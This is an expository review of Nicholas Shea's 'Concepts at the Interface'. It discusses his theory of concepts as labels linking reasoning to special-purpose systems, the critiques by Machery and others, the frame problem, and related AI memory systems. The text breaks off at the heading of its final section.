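# Nicholas Shea's "Concepts at the Interface": its theory of conceptual thought, its critics and its bearing on language models

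## The views of concepts that Shea sets out to combine

In philosophy and psychology, a concept is a component of thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and can reuse either in other thoughts. Philosophers have mostly studied the role of concepts in logical reasoning. Psychologists have mostly studied how people apply concepts to what is in front of them, since that is what participants in experiments do. Both have neglected how a person who is just sitting and thinking reaches a new conclusion about what is the case or what to do, and what concepts contribute to this. Nicholas Shea (2024) takes up this question in *Concepts at the Interface*.

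Shea works within the representational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a causal process among physical items, ultimately in the brain, that carry meaning. A calculating machine is a simple example of such a process. Some positions of its wheels stand for numbers, and the designer has arranged the wheels so that the positions for 6 and 7 mechanically produce the position for 42. Shea tries to explain how processes of this kind could make up human thinking, but not how physical things come to have meaning in the first place. He offers no theory of what makes a concept of dogs refer to dogs, because he thinks it would be premature to build one before knowing how conceptual thought works.

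Instead of defining "concept", Shea gives examples (dog, number, heavy, and, Monday, Mandela) and says that each is a mental representation that people can freely recombine with others when they deliberate. This usage excludes much that other researchers count as conceptual. For example, listeners hear speech sounds as falling into sharp categories, but most of them never deliberate about those categories. Similarly, an animal can reliably sort pictures by kind without having a concept of that kind in Shea's sense.

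### Mental words, perceptual simulations and stores of knowledge

Jerry Fodor held that people think in a language of thought, in which concepts are mental words that the mind combines much as grammar combines spoken ones. The view's main strength is that it explains how people can think new thoughts, such as that of a skiing crab in a graduation gown, without having seen what they describe. It also explains how people can distinguish the thought that man bites dog from the thought that dog bites man, although both contain the same concepts. Concepts can be combined regardless of subject matter, so someone who can think that Layla loves Rishi can apply any relation they have a concept of to any pair of individuals they have concepts of. This is roughly what Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. The view also accounts for logical reasoning, because logical rules operate on thoughts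 with a sentence-like structure. Shea cites evidence that people who have lost nearly all language can still solve arithmetical and logical puzzles, so the ability may not be just silent speech.

According to Shea, Fodor's view omits most of what happens next. The thought of the crab brings to mind snow, skis, some arrangement of legs and the assumption that he is going downhill, and a string of mental words contains none of that. Fodor himself did not see how a process that takes a premise or two at a time could choose the best explanation of some evidence in a realistic time, since this requires weighing many considerations against one another. Shea replies that other kinds of computation can handle many items together. For instance, the brain's map of space plausibly computes over a whole array of locations at once. He concedes that this does not yet show how people find the best explanation.

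The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz start from the imagery and hold that concepts consist of perceptual material. Barsalou makes the strong claim that a concept is a simulation of a perceptual state. This explains why thinking about dogs brings to mind how they look, feel and smell. Barsalou and his colleagues have also collected a large body of data in which sensory and motor processing affects conceptual thinking. In an older line of work, begun by Shepard and Metzler in 1971, people judged whether one picture showed a rotated version of another. The results indicated that people solve the problem with representations that resemble perceptual ones but do not come directly from the senses. However, because pictures prompted the rotation, this work is more informative about simulation than about concepts.

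Shea takes the simulations seriously and leaves open whether they could be the concepts themselves. He objects that Barsalou and Prinz underrate the ability to use such material in general-purpose ways, as when a thinker combines any concept with any other or reasons with "not" and "if". Some of the specialised knowledge that thinking draws on, such as the map of space, also belongs to no single sense. Evidence from neurological patients counts against the strong claim too. In 2009, Mahon and Caramazza discussed patients who lack the motor abilities and motor activity that normally go with using a concept like hammer, but who can still name such objects in pictures and explain what they are for.

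Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, builds on a different part of psychology, the study of categorisation. People treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, which suggests that they store a prototype, a set of typical features. On other occasions they compare a thing with remembered examples, or rely on something like a theory. Children, for instance, reach a stage at which they give an animal's insides more weight than its appearance when deciding what it is. Machery argued in 2009 that a concept, as psychologists use the word, is a body of knowledge about a category that people use by default when they categorise and infer, and that therefore helps explain how they do both. But in the experiments, people use different bodies of knowledge about the same category on different occasions, so Machery concluded that there are no concepts in this sense.

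Shea accepts the experiments but drops the requirement. He separates the store of information about dogs from the representation that a thinker manipulates when deliberating about dogs. He uses the word "concept" only for the representation, which he takes to be a temporary label in working memory. Machery (2026), in a review also titled *Concepts at the Interface*, confirms that he and Shea disagree on this point. Part of their disagreement is about how to use the word "concept". The substantive part is about whether the representation that combines with others in reasoning really is separate from the information it calls up, which is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

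Shea draws heavily on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp for his account of what the store contains. Camp argues that people think of a person, a food or a pet through sensory, emotional and evaluative responses as well as explicit beliefs. She calls these responses, which portray the thing in a certain light, characterizations. Classifying someone as a racist, for example, usually brings a feeling of moral disapproval. Unlike Camp, Shea does not require characterizations to be very similar from one person to another.

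Shea acknowledges that others had already proposed that concepts connect reasoning to other resources, and says his contribution is how he combines the existing ideas. He asks readers to judge the account as a whole, by its empirical support, its coherence and what it can explain, and does not argue against his rivals point by point. This standard is reasonable for a framework but lenient, since a rival account might fit the same findings just as well. The case for his account therefore depends largely on the explanatory successes he claims, including an answer to the frame problem, the puzzle of how a mind finds the memories relevant to a question without checking all of them.

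### Two routes to Paris

One of the book's examples shows why Shea thinks a theory needs both halves. Someone idly thinking about Paris recalls that it is the capital of France and that they have always wanted to visit every capital in Europe. France is in Europe, so they decide to go, and to look for tickets at the weekend. The same person might instead have imagined elegant streets, lively cafés and a shady spot in a formal garden, drawing on memories of past events and borrowed stereotypes. They would have liked these scenes and decided to look for tickets.

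When the thinker reasons, every step is a thought that they could put into a sentence. When they imagine, they rely largely on what Shea calls special-purpose systems, which are each suited to only some kinds of content. These are the systems for perception, motor control, emotion and memory for places. Shea calls using them to work out what is or would be the case simulation. He calls the situation that the mind builds up in doing so, here an afternoon in Paris, a suppositional scenario. Fodor's theory explains the reasoning well, and Barsalou's and Prinz's theories explain the imagined scenes well. None of these theories explains how the same thought of Paris can start either process, or how a series of images can end in an intention that the person then reasons from. The example is an illustration and isn't evidence by itself, and most real decisions presumably mix reasoning and imagining.

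### The distinctions behind the theory

Shea distinguishes steps in thought by what makes them faithful to content, meaning that the conclusion is likely to be true when the premises are. This distinction replaces the natural contrast between reasoning that follows rules and imagination that works by association, which he thinks groups too many different things together. The inference from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" to "Socrates is mortal" is faithful because of the meaning of "all", so it still works with other individuals and other properties. Shea calls a step content-general when its faithfulness depends at most on broadly logical terms of this sort, among which he includes "most" and "probable". Such a step need not be strictly valid. Someone who believes whatever is more than 95 per cent probable will sometimes be wrong, but not often, whatever the subject.

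A content-specific step is faithful only because of its particular subject matter. The step from "Cyrus is a dog" to "Cyrus barks" is useful, but the same step would fail if Cyrus were a goldfish. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had already argued that such inferences in language are not logical ones with a missing premise, and Shea extends the point well beyond language. A desert ant on a winding path keeps track of the way home by a calculation that is roughly right only because its quantities are angles and distances. Content-specificity is a matter of degree. Children's approximate arithmetic applies to arrays of any objects, but it makes sense only for quantities.

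An experiment by Lea, Mulligan and Walton, which Shea describes, suggests a way to find out whether a premise such as "dogs bark" is absent from an inference or just unspoken. People read a story about Nathan, who is late for a wedding. The story says that if Nathan arrives after the food is served, there will be no chance to give a speech. Nathan arrives when the guests are halfway through the meal, yet the groom's mother later praises the speech. Readers slowed down at this contradiction if they had read the "if" sentence shortly before or something reminded them of it, but not if it came ten sentences earlier and nothing reminded them. By contrast, nobody needs to be told that a delicate vase thrown at a wall will break. So only some inferences need an explicit premise. The vase example does not show that thought can pass directly from one concept to another, however, because readers might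 have imagined the crash. Shea treats whether such direct steps exist as an empirical question.

A second distinction concerns how representations combine. In a map, relations between the parts represent relations between the things those parts stand for. Shea's main example is the hippocampus, a brain region that contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is at a particular spot. While the animal rests, one cell can activate another, which represents that the two spots are close together. This is useful for planning routes, but it can express only how near two places are to each other. A list of students ordered by test score has the same limit, since the order cannot also show who likes whom. Sentences do not have this limit, because the grammar of "Aisha loves Milly" also works for "Aisha owes Milly money". Shea holds that concepts combine in this general-purpose way.

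One objection is that a sentence is only a very abstract map, in which the way the words combine stands for an object's having a property. Johan Heemskerk and Gualtiero Piccinini put that reading in the title of their commentary, "Predication as Structural Representation", for the Brains Blog *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. Shea tentatively rejects it because, if the combination stood for a relation of "having", something else would seem to be needed to tie that relation to the object and the property, and so on without end. He adds that even if the objection is right, "having a property" restricts what people can express far less than "being near" does, and the rest of his theory needs only this weaker claim.

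The two distinctions tend to coincide. Map-like structures usually go with content-specific steps, and sentence-like structures make content-general steps possible. But Shea insists that the link is not necessary. The thought about Cyrus, for example, is made up of concepts, yet the step from dog to barking is content-specific.

Shea uses the term informational model for any collection of interconnected representations that can support planning or other inferences to new conclusions. The facts that a person remembers about Paris form one, and so does a map of the neighbourhood or the motor system's expectations about where a moving arm will go. Park, Miller and Boorman had participants learn how sixteen people ranked in competence and in popularity, showing them only pairs who were one rank apart. When participants later had to compare people further apart, a brain area known for mapping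 space showed a grid-like pattern of activity that reflected the social ranks. This is why Shea calls such systems special-purpose rather than specific to one domain. Machery doubts that the notion of an informational model is clear enough, because it is unclear what makes a model one about cats. Being relevant to thinking about cats is not enough, since anything might be relevant, and it is hard to see how a motor program could refer to cats. Shea can explain what place cells represent by their job in planning routes, but it is less obvious what would explain this for the mixture of images, feelings and habits that goes with a concept like cat.

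Shea uses the term "cognitive playground", adapted from a phrase of the neuroscientist Claire Sergent, for the shared space in which these different kinds of representation affect one another. For example, someone at a party thinks of joining the nearest group, sees that the encounter could be tense, and picks a physically more awkward way through the room. That choice depends on representations of furniture, bodies and feelings. The playground resembles the "global workspace" of some theories of consciousness, but Shea does not use it to explain consciousness. It depends on working memory, the capacity to keep a few representations active and manipulate them, so it can hold only a few at a time. People should therefore be better at spotting conflicts between beliefs they have considered together than between beliefs stored in long-term memory, where contradictions could survive for years.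 Shea reports some empirical support for this kind of fragmentation.

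## How a concept links reasoning to specialised knowledge

Shea explains how thoughts and images come together in the cognitive playground by describing a concept as a plug-and-play device with a plug at each end. One plug connects it to other concepts in reasoning, and the other to special-purpose systems.

### From a question to a decision

Shea's main example is a shopper who wonders whether a chair will fit in the car. The shopper forms this thought by combining working-memory labels for the chair, the car and fitting inside. The labels activate stored information, including an image of the car's interior and what the sensorimotor systems have learned about turning bulky objects. The shopper uses this information to build a suppositional scenario and try different ways of loading the chair. The chair probably won't go in as it is, but it might with the back seat down and the legs first.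 The shopper then categorises the outcome, much as they would something they saw, and concludes that the chair fits. This conclusion is again a sentence-like thought, so the shopper can reason from it in a few steps to a decision to buy.

The shopper may also notice something in the scenario that they hadn't thought to ask about, for instance that the chair would leave no room for the children.

Shea gives two explanations of how people can learn something new by consulting their own minds. Some information sits in systems that reasoning cannot consult directly. Other information is implicit in how a system moves from one representation to the next, rather than stored as a fact, so people can use it only by running the system. Afterwards they can store the result as an explicit belief, such as "if I turn the chair on its side, it will fit", and need not imagine the scene again. Information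 can also move the other way, as when a child who practises multiplication tables starts with the explicit fact that 7 × 8 = 56 and ends up giving the answer automatically.

Shea models this process on the way place cells in the hippocampus help to plan routes. As a rat explores, connections form between the cells for neighbouring spots. In Shea's simplified account of how the rat later plans a route, the system starts at the goal, tries several chains of cells back to the rat's present position, picks the shortest and guides the rat along it in the opposite direction. While the system tries out routes, the cells work offline, cut off from the senses and movement. This works because the connections between the cells match the layout of the place.

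Shea proposes that concepts let people do this deliberately and with many systems at once. Unlike a place cell, the label for the car can also be part of a thought about anything. Replay in the hippocampus is probably too fast to be deliberate, and rats do it without concepts in Shea's sense. Replay therefore shows that brains can use representations offline, but not that people use labels to do so.

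### Labels and pointers

Shea identifies labels with temporary representations that hold whatever matters to the current task. Neuroscientists usually locate these representations in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Labels resemble pointers in computer science, which represent the address where a computer keeps information. For example, a university's timetabling program might have a pointer to the number of students on a course. A programmer can write "divide by 15 and round up" to get the number of seminar groups without knowing how many students there are. Similarly, people can combine the concept of Paris with other concepts regardless of what they know about Paris.

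Shea prefers the word "label" because the comparison with a computer is inexact in several ways. A computer must copy information to a central processor before using it, but a special-purpose system can process what a label activates without moving it. A label also works in both directions, since the sight of a dog can activate the label for dogs. People may also sometimes move directly from one label to another, such as from dog to barking, without using the information that the labels give access to.

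The theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith has developed a different kind of pointer, the semantic pointer. His model compresses a detailed perceptual representation into a more abstract one, from which it can rebuild an approximation of the original. A semantic pointer for dogs therefore keeps some of the structure of how dogs look, as a thumbnail does with a photograph. Shea's labels need not resemble what they give access to. Such arbitrary labels make it easier to explain why people can combine any concept with any other, but semantic pointers help more in explaining how a thought shapes the images that follow. Shea uses such models as illustrations and does not commit himself to any existing one.

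### What the experiments and the patients show

The theory needs evidence that people reach conclusions by simulation, and that the representations they combine in thought are separate from the information those representations activate. Most of the experiments support only the first claim.

Shea cites a study by Schwartz and Black (1999), who asked people how far various glasses could be tipped before water spilled. If two glasses are equally tall and filled to the same level, the wider one spills at a smaller angle. People who only reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tilting the glasses got it right. Their motor systems seem to have held knowledge that they could not use through reasoning alone.

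Bascandziev and Carey (2022), in *Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments*, tested whether simulation can change an explicit belief. Many six-year-olds say that a grain of rice weighs nothing. The researchers balanced a card on a support made of six popsicle sticks and asked 119 children about adding grains to one side. One group watched an experimenter add them, and the other only imagined it. Both groups then moved on to supports of three sticks and one stick. On the one-stick support, a single real grain always tipped the card, and 51 of the 60 children in the imagining group predicted that it would. After the task, the number of children who said that a grain of rice weighs something rose from 28 to 48 in this group, and from 25 to 48 among the 59 who watched.

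Almost all the children knew that zeros add up to zero, so they could have argued that a pile of weightless grains would weigh nothing. None did, which suggests that they relied on simulation, although young children may not be able to report all their reasoning. No group answered the questions without either experiment, so some of the improvement may have come from the questioning, especially as the experimenter asked children who had doubts whether any piece of wood could be thin enough. The result fits Shea's account well, because an imagined event seems to have changed a general judgement. But Barsalou and Prinz, who hold that concepts consist of perceptual material, would expect this too.

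Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013) studied how people imagine foods they have never tasted, such as tea jelly. Brain cells respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. So if people imagine tea jelly by reusing their representation of tea, their response to tea jelly should be weaker just after thinking of tea than after thinking of avocado. The researchers found this pattern in 19 people, in the hippocampus and in part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to judge value. The effect faded as people imagined the foods repeatedly. Shea infers that they had by then formed a direct connection between the concept of tea jelly and an imagined taste. The experiment is good evidence that people build new scenarios out of familiar parts. But it does not favour Shea over Barsalou, because people might have combined the tastes without combining separate labels.

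Research on how people learn new categories bears more directly on the idea of two plugs. Shea describes how people can deliberately look for a rule based on one or two features, which they do worse if another task occupies their working memory. They can also learn a category automatically from many features at once. A second task then hardly disturbs them, but they need prompt feedback, and they do worse if the experimenter swaps the response keys. Shea takes this to mean that people can connect the same concept to the world from either end. However, the key-swapping result suggests that automatic learners may partly be learning which button to press, and it is not obvious that this involves a concept.

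The best evidence for the second claim comes from patients. Semantic dementia typically follows damage to the front of both temporal lobes, and patients lose their knowledge of most kinds of thing. When they see a picture of a cup, they cannot name it or explain what to do with it. Semantic aphasia follows damage to the left prefrontal cortex or to an area further back on the left side. These patients make similar-looking mistakes, but simple tasks show that they still know a good deal. They struggle to select and organise what they know. They do better with hints and worse with distractions, and they confuse associated things such as squirrels and nuts. Shea concludes that the brain stores information about a category separately from the means of using it.

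The contrast supports that separation, but it doesn't yet support labels in particular. Machery, who identifies concepts with bodies of knowledge, could say that people with semantic aphasia keep their concepts but lose control over them. Shea also cites evidence that the ability to combine concepts freely depends on prefrontal representations, which supports labels more directly. Lambon Ralph and colleagues argue that all the information about a category connects to a single hub in the anterior temporal lobe. If they are right, a follower of Fodor could reply that the hub's permanent representation of the category is the mental word Fodor had in mind. Shea can accept such a hub, but he holds that people reason with a separate label that reaches the information through it.

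### Man bites dog

Even if labels activate the right information, this does not explain how people imagine the right scene. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" contain the same three concepts, so their labels give access to the same information about men, dogs and biting. If the mind just arranged this information in the most plausible way, people would presumably imagine the dog biting in both cases. How the labels combine must therefore affect what each contributes.

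Shea finds that existing models leave out how something's role in a thought affects what we retrieve about it. Several can record which label stands for the biter, but they keep this record apart from the stored information, so it does not affect what the model retrieves. Frankland and Greene found that one part of the temporal lobe represents who acts and another represents who undergoes the action. This would explain why a biting dog and a bitten dog bring different things to mind, but not how the brain derives both from its stored information about dogs.

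Shea's tentative solution begins with a simpler case. The label for green gives access to many shades. In the thought of a green leaf, the label for leaf narrows these to the shades that leaves have, and in the thought of a green sea, the label for sea narrows them differently. He then notes that in perception, something about a scene makes an observer think that the man is biting the dog and not the reverse, so only some of the ways a man can look count as his doing the biting. Because labels work in both directions, the same restriction can apply in imagination. When the label for man is in the biter's position, it activates only representations of a man doing something, and the label for biting narrows these to a man using his teeth. A matching restriction applies to the label for dog.

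This works best for actions such as biting, which changes how the biter looks. It is harder to apply to the thought that the cup is to the left of the plate, since a cup looks the same on either side of the plate. The restriction would have to apply to the whole arrangement and not to each object's appearance, and Shea doesn't say how the labels would do this.

### When two thoughts use the same concept

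Treating a concept as a temporary label raises the question of what makes thoughts about cats today and last week count as uses of the same concept. For Shea, two uses within one episode of thinking belong to the same concept if they involve the same label, meaning a pattern of brain activity that the rest of the system treats in the same way. Across episodes, the patterns may differ, but the uses belong to the same concept if their labels connect to the same store of information. That store can gain and lose facts over the years and still be the same store.

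This applies only within one person. Two people's concepts can refer to the same thing, but Shea does not count them as the same concept in any stronger sense. One person can also have two concepts of the same thing without realising it, like someone who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. The store does not determine what the concept refers to, so people can be wrong about most of what they believe about cats and still be thinking about them.

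Machery objects that Shea has not explained what connects a label to one store rather than to everything else in the mind. A thought about cats brings up different information on different occasions, so the connection can only be a tendency to activate certain things. But thinking about cats might also make someone think about poetry. If that counts as a connection, the label connects to everything, and calling it a label for anything in particular is misleading.

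Shea begins to answer this in his book. He says that the store holds information about a thing, not whatever people associate with it. The store for salt includes its link to a savoury taste but not its link to pepper. This gives the right result for poetry, but it brings back the question of what makes a piece of information count as being about cats. He could perhaps appeal to how people use the information. An image of a cat's fur adds to how the imagined cat looks, and it would be wrong if cats had scales. A memory of a poem turns attention to the poem, and no fact about cats could make it wrong. This test might even cover motor habits, since a way of stroking cats can suit them or not. But Shea would still have to explain why the habit should be judged by how well it suits cats in particular, so Machery's objection shows that he cannot entirely postpone the theory of meaning.

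Machery's other objection is about logic. To infer that Socrates is mortal from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human", a formal process has to detect that the same symbol for human occurs in both premises. It can detect only features of the symbols themselves, such as their shape, not which store of information each connects to. So if a concept's identity depends on its connections, it seems unsuited to formal reasoning. In a reply that Machery reports, Shea suggested to him that labels keep the same form within an episode of reasoning. Machery then asks why they should not keep it across episodes as well.

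The reply answers the objection as it stands, because symbols need to match only while someone is taking a logical step. As for Machery's question, labels might change because working memory has few places and has to reuse them. Shea describes a model by the psychologist Klaus Oberauer in which a handful of temporary representations can each attach to any item from long-term memory. But people often reason from premises they learned long ago. If the labels have changed since then, the mind must first express the remembered premise in its current labels, which requires recognising that the old and current labels connect to the same stores. Shea's account of formal reasoning therefore relies on a matching step that is not itself formal, and he does not describe how it works.

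### Language and predication

One way to make labels more definite would be to identify them with words. In *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, the philosopher Eric Margolis notes that people often talk problems through in their heads, and that Shea does not explain what this inner speech contributes. Margolis's boldest proposal is that people need language to combine information from different specialised systems. A weaker one is that language makes unusual combinations easier. Without words, it might never occur to anyone to put "colourless", "green" and "ideas" together. Inner speech might also trigger simulations, as when the word "Paris" brings up images of cafés, and the simulations might prompt more inner speech in a cycle.

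Shea replies that he wanted his account to be neutral on these questions, and he finds the weaker proposals plausible. Against the strongest, he mentions experiments in which people remembered sequences of positions around an octagon or noticed a wrong sound in a series. These tasks may involve fairly general computations that do not use language. But each task uses only one kind of material, so neither shows that people can combine information from different systems without words. A similar limit applies to the evidence that people with severe language loss can solve arithmetical and logical puzzles.

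Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, also suggest that labels may be the brain's encodings of words, or something close to them. On their view, people compress detailed simulations into sentence-like thoughts and expand those thoughts into simulations, which is closer to Eliasmith's model than to Shea's. They think this exchange is less puzzling if sentence-like thoughts represent in the same basic way as maps. The thought that an orange is round is true exactly when the orange has that property, whatever "having" a property turns out to be. They therefore think we can treat predication, the joining of a subject to a predicate, as standing for a relation without first solving the regress that worries Shea. They add that relations differ in how much they restrict what people can represent. For example,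 anything in space can be above something else, but not everything can have something inside it. Predication might be the least restrictive case.

Shea replies that being neutral about "having" means allowing that there may be no such relation for the combination to represent. He also denies that compression alone would make a map more general. If the hippocampal map lost detail about places, one cell activating another would still mean only that two places are close together. But he is interested in the idea that a system could compress the relations themselves. A system that represents bumping, hitting and throwing might come to represent causing in general, and Camp has suggested to him that predication could have developed by loosening the restrictions further. In that case, thoughts and maps would differ only in degree. Heemskerk and Piccinini accept that even then the difference might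 be so large that concepts would have to mediate between them.

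## What the theory claims to explain: relevance, meaning and self-monitoring

Shea's most ambitious claim is that his account helps explain how people find relevant information in memory. When someone is deciding what to have for breakfast, deforestation in Borneo can be relevant, because the margarine might contain palm oil from land that used to be rainforest. Fodor called relevance isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant. The frame problem is how people find what is relevant when no simple rule picks it out in advance and checking every belief would take far too long. Machery explains that the name originally referred to a narrower puzzle about updating beliefs, such as why someone who learns that a blue ball has moved to another room doesn't reconsider its colour.

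The problem is especially hard when someone has to choose the best explanation of some evidence, which is the case that troubled Fodor. For example, someone who concludes that human activity has caused most of the warming since industrialisation has to weigh measurements, models and arguments that do not all support the same answer. Fodor called how this kind of thinking works the great mystery of cognitive science. In 2000 he blamed the frame problem for the failures of artificial intelligence, complaining that no machine could yet summarise a text or translate everyday English into everyday Italian.

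### From trained responses to explicit memories

Machines now do both using deep neural networks, which learn from huge numbers of examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. Each example has already affected the weights, so a trained network uses them to respond to a new input without searching through its examples. Shea therefore says that such networks avoid the frame problem rather than solve it. They treat context as more input. A shout of "fire!" calls for one reaction if it comes from the theatre manager and another if it comes from an actor in the play, and a network can learn both reactions if its input includes what happened before the shout.

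This approach runs into what Shea calls the if-then problem, which he takes from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. Suppose someone walking home one evening notices that a tree has come into fruit. The next morning, they should turn left at a fork in the path to reach it, but if the tree had been bare, they should turn right. To get this right by trained responses alone, they would need a response for every sequence of observations they might make between the tree and the fork, and a different response for the same sequence without the fruit. The number of possible sequences soon becomes unmanageable. With only two possible observations at each of twenty moments, there would be over a million.

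Networks get much further than Fodor expected because they generalise, so they do not have to learn each history separately. Shea argues that longer histories demand ever more training and processing power, so the approach must eventually fail. This argument is less convincing for language models that can look back over the text they have received, because that text already works rather like a store of explicit memories.

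An explicit memory is the obvious remedy. If the person stores the fact that the tree is in fruit, they can recall it at the fork, whatever has happened in between. They can also learn from a single event, although working out what to do with a memory takes more effort than giving a trained response. And they can reason about situations that no training has prepared them for. Einstein, for example, imagined chasing a beam of light at the speed of light and inferred that he should see an electromagnetic field at rest. But reasoning needs premises, and finding the right ones among thousands of stored facts raises the frame problem again.

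Shea illustrates this with AI systems that combine trained networks with explicit memories. He describes a 2016 system by Graves and colleagues that repeated whatever had worked best in the most similar past situation, which it found by searching its entire memory. In 2023, Park and colleagues simulated a community of characters by giving a language model a record of everything that had happened to each of them. At each step the system chose a few memories to add to the model's input, according to how recent, important and relevant they were. To calculate relevance, it compared the present situation with every event in the character's record.

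*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel et al., 2017) describes a system that needs less computation. It keeps a separate memory for each action, linking past situations to estimates of how well the action works in them. To evaluate an action, it takes a weighted average of the estimates for only about 50 of the most similar situations, which it finds with an approximate method designed for very large memories. Shea objects that this still approximates a search of the whole store. Even so, the system suggests that finding similar memories quickly is a manageable engineering problem. Ensuring that the similar memories are the relevant ones is harder.

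### Borrowing relevance from special-purpose systems

In Shea's view, people combine trained responses with explicit memories and also use their trained systems to find premises for reasoning. He contrasts this with the philosopher Peter Carruthers's suggestion that someone considering a statement searches the information stored under each concept in it. People know far too much about toast to check it all, and the search could still miss the fact about palm oil if it is stored under margarine.

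Shea proposes that a concept activates special-purpose systems, each of which brings up only the one or two considerations that its training has made prominent. In his example, a great-aunt arrives at a family gathering. Simulating her movements suggests that she will head for the gap on the sofa, and simulating the family's relationships suggests that she will be rude to the person sitting next to it. Neither simulation requires searching a list of facts, and the thinker can then reason about what to do. Because concepts give access to many such systems, with different built-in assumptions about what matters, Shea thinks that consulting several of them can approximate a search for relevant considerations that could come from anywhere.

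Some of these systems represent things in a space where similar items are close together. Shea cites a study in which Huth and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they listened to hours of radio stories. Across much of the cortex, the activity reflected broad dimensions of meaning, such as one running from perceptual and physical words to words about people. Someone deciding how to treat a new acquaintance could use such a space to find a similar person nearby and recall how they treated them. This takes little computation, because past experience has already shaped the space. Shea compares it to a comet, which responds to the gravitational field at its location rather than to each planet and asteroid in turn.

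What counts as similar depends on the question, and a study of word meanings shows how one space could be used to answer several questions. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) used a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. To make a size scale for animals, they subtracted the numbers for "small" from those for "large", did the same with pairs of words with similar meanings, and averaged the differences. They then measured how far along the resulting line each animal's name fell.

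A toy example with two invented numbers per word shows how this works. If "small" is at (1, 2) and "large" is at (4, 6), the direction from small to large is (3, 4), with length 5. An animal at (x, y) then has a size score of (3x + 4y)/5. If "safe" is at (1, 4) and "dangerous" is at (5, 1), the direction from safe to dangerous is (4, −3), and the danger score is (4x − 3y)/5.

| Animal | Position (invented) | Size score | Danger score |
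|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (7, 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Dolphin | (2, 5) | 5.2 | −1.4 |
| Wasp | (4, −2) | 0.8 | 4.4 |

In the space as a whole, the tiger is closer to the wasp than to the dolphin. Someone who wants to know which animals would fit in the tiger's crate should use the size scale, where the tiger's nearest neighbour is the dolphin, but to know which animals to keep away from they should use the danger scale, where its nearest neighbour is the wasp.

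With real word embeddings, the method works moderately well. Grand and colleagues compared its results with ratings from 1,400 people for 52 combinations of a category and a feature. The median correlation was 0.47, and the method typically put 65 per cent of pairs of items in the same order as people did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation was 0.94 for how male or female first names are, but slightly negative for how expensive cities are. Shea describes the study as a comparison with a deep neural network, although the main results come from a simpler model called GloVe. More importantly, the study shows what information is present in patterns of word use, not that people retrieve memories in this way.

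### Is similarity the same as relevance?

Machery thinks that Shea may be on the right track, but doubts that the account addresses the hardest part of the problem. He points out that reasoning, above all in science, has to be open to relevant information from anywhere. Explaining how simulations supply some relevant information does not explain this openness. Shea could reply that reasoning takes many of its premises from simulations and is only as open as they allow. Shea also suggests that scientists may search widely as a group, by looking in different places and sharing what they find. But someone judging the causes of climate change must also weigh the evidence once they have it. On this, Shea offers only the general point that brains can process many items together, so Machery's objection still holds for inference to the best explanation.

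Machery also sees a tension between limited stores of information and unlimited relevance. If a concept gives access to only a limited store, thinking with it will miss relevant things outside that store, but if it gives access to everything, it faces his objection about cats and poetry. The tension is less damaging than it looks, because one thought can lead to another. If the store for toast includes margarine, that can bring palm oil to mind, and palm oil can bring to mind plantations in Borneo. Each store can therefore stay small while the chain of thought reaches information far outside it. However, the chain could just as easily run from toast to toasters to the electricity bill, so something has to keep it relevant.

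Machery's most serious objection is that similarity is not relevance. Changing which things count as similar helps only if the thinker does so in a relevant way, and finding that way may raise the frame problem again. Shea's explanation of the breakfast example is open to this objection. He says the thinker might organise foods by environmental impact, which would contrast margarine with sliced apple and bring the plantations to mind. But this works only if the thinker is already considering environmental impact, and not price or calories.

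Semantic projection cannot answer the objection, because the researchers chose the scales. In *Semantic projection*, an earlier version of the paper, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) explain that they did so by combining their own intuitions with ratings from 50 people, who said how likely they were to describe each category in terms of each feature. People had therefore judged that danger is a sensible way to compare animals before the researchers applied the method.

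Shea answers that context selects the dimension, much as the thought of a sea narrows the shades of green that come to mind. This is plausible in familiar situations, since people can learn which dimensions matter for which decisions. But this learning is itself a trained response, so it may fail in situations unlike any they have met, which is where the if-then problem arises. Shea adds that people have deliberate techniques for such cases, such as looking up a random word in a dictionary, asking "who, what, where, when, why", or learning from others to think about cooking fuel before a mountaineering trip. These techniques avoid Machery's circle because people can use them without knowing beforehand which dimension is relevant. But finding a useful word at random takes luck, and the advice about fuel helps only on trips where fuel matters.

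Shea claims only a partial solution, and he repeats this in his reply to the Brains Blog commentaries. People often overlook things they would find obviously relevant if they thought of them, so a theory of human thinking should not predict a perfect search. None of Machery's objections refutes Shea's modest claim. But a theory that says people sometimes find relevant information and sometimes miss it fits almost any result. It would be easier to test if it predicted what they miss. For instance, it might predict that someone who has never compared foods by environmental impact will rarely think of palm oil at breakfast, however much they know about Borneo.

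### Drawing on meaning

Shea also uses his account to explain how thinking can draw on the meaning of a concept. If thinking is a physical process that depends on the form of representations, their meaning can seem to play no part. Someone could infer by logic that Socrates is mortal, for example, without understanding anything about Socrates or mortality. Content-specific steps, however, can draw on meaning. Someone who goes straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" probably acquired the habit because the concept refers to dogs and dogs bark. Simulations involve many such steps. Oddly, this implies that a person who makes the premise "dogs bark" explicit, and reasons logically from it, draws less on their understanding of dogs. Shea accepts this. The person still has the understanding, but the logical step does not use it, which is why logic can take people beyond what they understand.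 He does not claim to have shown that meaning causes anything. His explanation also assumes that the concept refers to dogs, unless the habit of inferring barking is part of what makes it do so, a stronger view that he leaves open. Either way, a full explanation would need the theory of meaning that he has postponed.

### Monitoring one's own thinking

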